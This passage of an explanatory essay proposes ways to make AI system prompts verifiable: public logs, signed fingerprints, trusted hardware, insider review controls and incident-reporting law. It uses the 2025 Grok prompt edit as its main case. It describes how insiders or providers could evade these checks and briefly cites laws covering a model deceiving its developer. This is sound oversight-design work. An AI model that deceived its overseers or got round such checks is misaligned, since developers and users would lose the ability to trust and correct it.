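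After the May 2025 incident, *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that if prompts are public, a rogue employee can't tamper with them without everyone knowing. This is true only if the servers can't use a prompt that isn't public. If the public collection is updated by hand, an employee can change the live prompt without changing the public copy.

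In the essay, the AI Futures Project also considers a company that publishes one prompt and secretly uses another. It expects ordinary corporate law to discourage this, since regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. It also proposes protecting whistleblowers so that employees who know about a secret version can report it. These are good reasons to think a large company would hesitate to lie about its prompts as a matter of policy. They apply less to a single insider, who may not care whether the edit makes the company's public statement false. They also depend on what the company has promised, since a statement like Anthropic's that it uses a prompt "in some chats" would remain true however many other versions it used.

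### What a complete disclosure would contain

A stronger promise would be that every request uses only text from a public list. Outsiders couldn't verify this, but they could disprove it with a single well-documented exception. The promise would make extraction much more useful, because if one user's extracted prompt contained a sentence that wasn't on the list, investigators could rule out an ordinary experiment and focus on whether the model had invented it.

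The table sets out what the list would need to include, and an earlier case in which each item would have helped.

| Information | What it would have settled |
|---|---|
| Every template and variant, including company text that fills its slots | What xAI put in Grok's "dynamic_prompt" slot |
| The targeting rule for each variant | Who could receive Claude Code's date marker |
| The number of accounts and requests affected | How many users had the strictest plan-mode instructions |
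| Start and end dates | Whether Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt changed in March 2024 or had two versions at once |
| All text that can arrive later, with its trigger | What Claude's long-conversation reminder contains |
| Controls outside the prompt | Which method Anthropic used for Fable 5's hidden safeguard |

After the May 2025 incident, someone asked xAI to disclose its controls outside the prompt. The Decoder reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point." The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the document that sets out how they intend a model to behave, because a patient manipulator could alter the model's behavior through training instead of the prompt.

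A provider wouldn't have to publish every prompt its software can assemble, since a reader can work out the combinations from the template and its switches. But it should report exactly how many accounts each version reaches. An edit that reaches 50 accounts out of 10 million affects 0.0005% of them, so in a table rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent, the published versions would still add up to 100% without it.

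#### What a provider could reasonably withhold

Providers have good reasons to keep some of this private. People can probe safeguards they know about, and a public list of fraud checks would help fraudsters avoid them. A targeting rule might name a business customer that wants its contract kept confidential. Prompts for staff can mention unreleased models, and competitors might learn about a company's planned features from its experiments.

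The AI Futures Project suggests blacking out dangerous passages, such as a list of secret bomb-making techniques that the model must not discuss. The company would explain what it had removed and have independent experts confirm that the passage contained nothing else. A similar arrangement could work for fraud checks and confidential customers. For an unreleased feature, the company could publish the text once the feature came out.

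Most of these reasons justify hiding the wording of a variant or the names of its recipients, but not the fact that a variant exists. Fraud checks are the hardest exception, because if Anthropic had announced that some date sentences contained a marker, resellers would have looked for it. In such cases, an independent auditor could see the whole entry while the public saw only that the provider had withheld something.

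### Checking a response against a public log

A list is more useful if people can check individual responses against it. They could do this with a cryptographic hash, which turns a text into a short code. Like the hash that sorts users into experiment groups, it always gives the same result for the same input. Changing even one character produces a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible, so the code can be used to identify the text.

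A simple scheme would work like this:

1. When reviewers approve a template, the provider adds its fingerprint and the date to a public log. It publishes the text as well, unless it has a reason to withhold it.
2. For each request, the server calculates the fingerprint of the template it is using.
3. The server sends the fingerprint with the response and signs it digitally, so that the provider can't later deny having sent it.
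4. The user's software looks for the fingerprint in the log and warns the user if it isn't there.

Suppose an insider, without approval, adds a sentence to the template for 50 accounts. The edited template has a new fingerprint that isn't in the log. If one of those 50 users has software that checks fingerprints against the log, it will warn them after the first response. The user doesn't have to extract the prompt, guess the edit's topic or compare findings with other users.

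The benefit depends on how many people run the check. If one user in 100 runs it, an edit that reaches 300 users will very probably trigger a warning, but one that reaches 50 may well not. If the provider built the check into its app, nearly every affected user would have it, but a dishonest provider could remove it. Independent software, such as a browser extension, would be more trustworthy.

Half of this scheme is easy to build, because Git, the tool behind GitHub, already calculates a hash, or fingerprint, for every version of every file, including the templates in xAI's collection. But Grok's responses don't come with a fingerprint that users could compare with the template's.

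A provider could also delete an embarrassing entry from the log or show different logs to different people. Independent groups should therefore keep their own dated copies and compare them, as Willison already keeps copies of Anthropic's prompts.

#### Slots and personal details

If the server fingerprinted only the template, an insider could put a biased sentence in one of its slots and the fingerprint would still match. If it instead calculated one fingerprint for the entire assembled prompt, the user's name, memories and the date would make almost every fingerprint unique, and those unique fingerprints would not be in the log.

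The server should therefore handle company text and personal details separately. Each piece of text the company writes, including reminders that arrive later, gets its own fingerprint and log entry. Personal details get a fingerprint that only the user receives and can check against a copy of those details. The provider never adds this fingerprint to the log.

Leaving names out of the log wouldn't be enough to protect people if it contained fingerprints, or hashes, of their details. A hash can't be reversed directly, but someone can guess the original text, hash it and see whether the result matches. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, and a computer can try all of them almost instantly. Even in a private receipt, the server should therefore add a long random value to the details before hashing them. Someone who later obtains the receipt without that value can't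 test guesses against the hash.

The provider should use a random code for withheld company text too, because a competitor could otherwise work out a short instruction by testing guesses. When the reason for secrecy ends, the provider can release the text and the code together, so that anyone can verify that the text matches what was originally logged.

#### If the server lies

This scheme works only if the server reports the correct fingerprint. A dishonest provider could give the model an altered prompt and send the user the fingerprint of the approved one, and the check would still pass. An insider who controls the software that calculates fingerprints could do the same.

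Trusted hardware is one defence. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can sign a fingerprint of the program they are running. The provider would publish a program that assembles the prompt, calculates its fingerprints and passes exactly that text to the model. The user's software would then check that the processor had signed the published program's fingerprint. If someone altered the program to misreport prompts, its fingerprint would change and the check would fail.

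This approach still requires users to trust the processor's manufacturer and experts to check that the published program does what it should. The protection must also extend all the way to the model, or another program could insert a sentence into the prompt after the check. To catch steering vectors or secret retraining, the processor would also have to certify the model's weights and the software that runs them.

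An auditor inside the company could make the same comparison without special hardware by recording the text as it enters the model and checking it against the fingerprint the user received. Software could do this for every request, since comparing two short codes takes very little computing power. But if the auditor relied on the provider's records, a dishonest provider could supply false ones. Some users should therefore send in the signed fingerprints they received, so that the auditor can look for requests missing from the records.

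| Change | Fingerprints from an honest server | Fingerprints verified by hardware or an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved edit to a template | Caught | Caught |
| Unapproved sentence in a slot | Caught if company text in slots has fingerprints | Same |
| Altered prompt sent with the approved fingerprint | Not applicable | Caught |
| Harmful edit that reviewers approved | Logged but not flagged | Same |
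| Retraining or a steering vector | Missed | Caught only if the verification covers the model |

Signed fingerprints would be useful even without either safeguard. A provider that used a secret prompt would have to sign a false statement with every affected response. If an employee later revealed the real prompt, users would have signed evidence that the statement was false. That would strengthen the legal deterrent the AI Futures Project relies on, at least where the company itself is responsible.

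### Controls on an insider

xAI's experience shows why a review policy can fail, since whoever edited the Grok bot's prompt in May 2025 got around it. Afterwards, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports, xAI promised measures to stop employees changing prompts without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

Review is much harder to avoid if the servers enforce it. When a second person approves a template, the system could add the template's fingerprint to a list, and the servers could reject any template not on the list. This would block unapproved templates before they reached users, whereas a monitoring team can respond only after users have received bad answers. The author of a change shouldn't be able to approve it or edit the list. Urgent corrections would still need a second person's approval, but a colleague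 on call could give it within minutes.

The company also needs a record that the person making the edit can't alter. It should contain the old and new text, the author, the approver, the targeting rule and the time. Having another team control the record makes it harder for an insider to change a prompt briefly and then erase the evidence.

The system could alert a reviewer outside the product team whenever a targeting rule names particular accounts or employers, or selects fewer than 1,000 people. Many alerts would have innocent causes, such as employees testing an unreleased feature, so the reviewer would need to read the prompt text and ask why those people should receive it. The system should also estimate how many requests a rule affects, because a rule can cover every account and still apply only to questions about one politician. An alert for rules affecting less than 0.1% of traffic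 would have flagged Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

Finally, the company can replay real requests. Software rebuilds the prompts for a sample of recent requests, using the same account details, settings and conversation history, but doesn't send them to the model. It then checks that every piece of company text is on the approved list. This tests what customers receive, whereas employees who try the product themselves may have a different version, as happened at Anthropic in spring 2026. Because the check is automatic, engineers need to read only the unexpected text, not private conversations.

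Replaying 10,000 random requests would very probably reveal an edit that affected as much traffic as Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but would have only about a 5% chance of revealing one that affected 50 requests in 10 million. Replaying some requests for every active targeting rule would help find edits aimed at small groups, unless the insider had bypassed the targeting system. A replay also misses an edit that someone has already removed, which is another reason to save fingerprints when the server first assembles each prompt.

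These controls work best against an employee acting alone. They are weaker when an owner or senior executive wants the edit, because the second approver may work for that person. In that case, an outside auditor or a protected way for employees to report wrongdoing is more useful.

xAI (2026) names insider threats among the dangers that its security measures should address, in a safety framework that took effect on 30 June. The company limits access according to employees' roles, encrypts model weights and monitors for unauthorized transfers. It also accepts reports from employees and watches public comments on X. But the framework discusses system prompts mainly as a way to make Grok refuse harmful requests, and its list of security measures doesn't include a public record of prompt changes. Limiting access by role could still have prevented the 2025 edits, if the people responsible had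 no need to change prompts.

#### Do experiments help or hide an insider?

Experiment software could help expose an insider because it keeps records. After the plan-mode test, for example, the engineer in charge could say roughly how many users had received the strictest version. An insider who used the same system for a covert edit would probably leave similar records. A change made by hand on a server might leave far fewer.

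Routine experiments can also make hidden edits harder to notice. A reviewer who sees many small prompt tests every week may approve another without much thought, especially if its stated purpose is to make answers shorter or friendlier. Users also get used to the possibility that other people's answers differ from theirs. When Anthropic investigated the decline in Claude Code in 2026, two unrelated experiments made one fault harder to reproduce, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

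An insider probably takes a greater risk by using the experiment system, but only if somebody reads its records. A company could require every prompt experiment to have a stated purpose, a named owner and an end date, and could have someone outside the team check a random selection. Experiments on political subjects, or on products that the company or its owners sell, should always get a closer look. Keeping the exact text of each prompt after an experiment ends also matters, because complaints may arrive weeks later.

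### What current rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring disclosure. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under one of its measures, a company must submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but not to the public. The report describes the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and "the system prompt".

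The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the measure on system prompts. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had taken no public position.

The measure refers to a single system prompt and doesn't mention variants, targeting rules or text added later. A company that uses several prompts with one model could submit the main one and reasonably claim to have complied. The AI Office would then know little more about variants than a user who had extracted the same text.

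Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They have to explain the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and keep the documents for at least five years. If a covert edit caused a serious incident, a proper investigation should find it. But an edit that quietly favoured a politician would probably never lead to a report, because nobody would know there was anything to investigate.

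California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The laws cover four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death or injury
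- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk

The Grok edit of May 2025 would not have qualified as an incident under either definition. Someone changed the bot's instructions but not its weights, and there is no evidence that the bot deceived xAI or that anyone was physically harmed. A more dangerous edit might qualify because of its consequences, but an unauthorized prompt change is not an incident in itself, and neither is a variant that a company approved and hid from its users.

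Companies' own policies may not require disclosure. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, although it would still have to follow the law.

The AI Futures Project thinks one large market could improve transparency everywhere by requiring companies to publish their prompts. That might work if every country received the same prompt, but a company that varies its prompts by region could comply by publishing only the version it uses in that market. To prevent this, the law would have to cover every version the company uses anywhere, or at least require the company to disclose that other versions exist.
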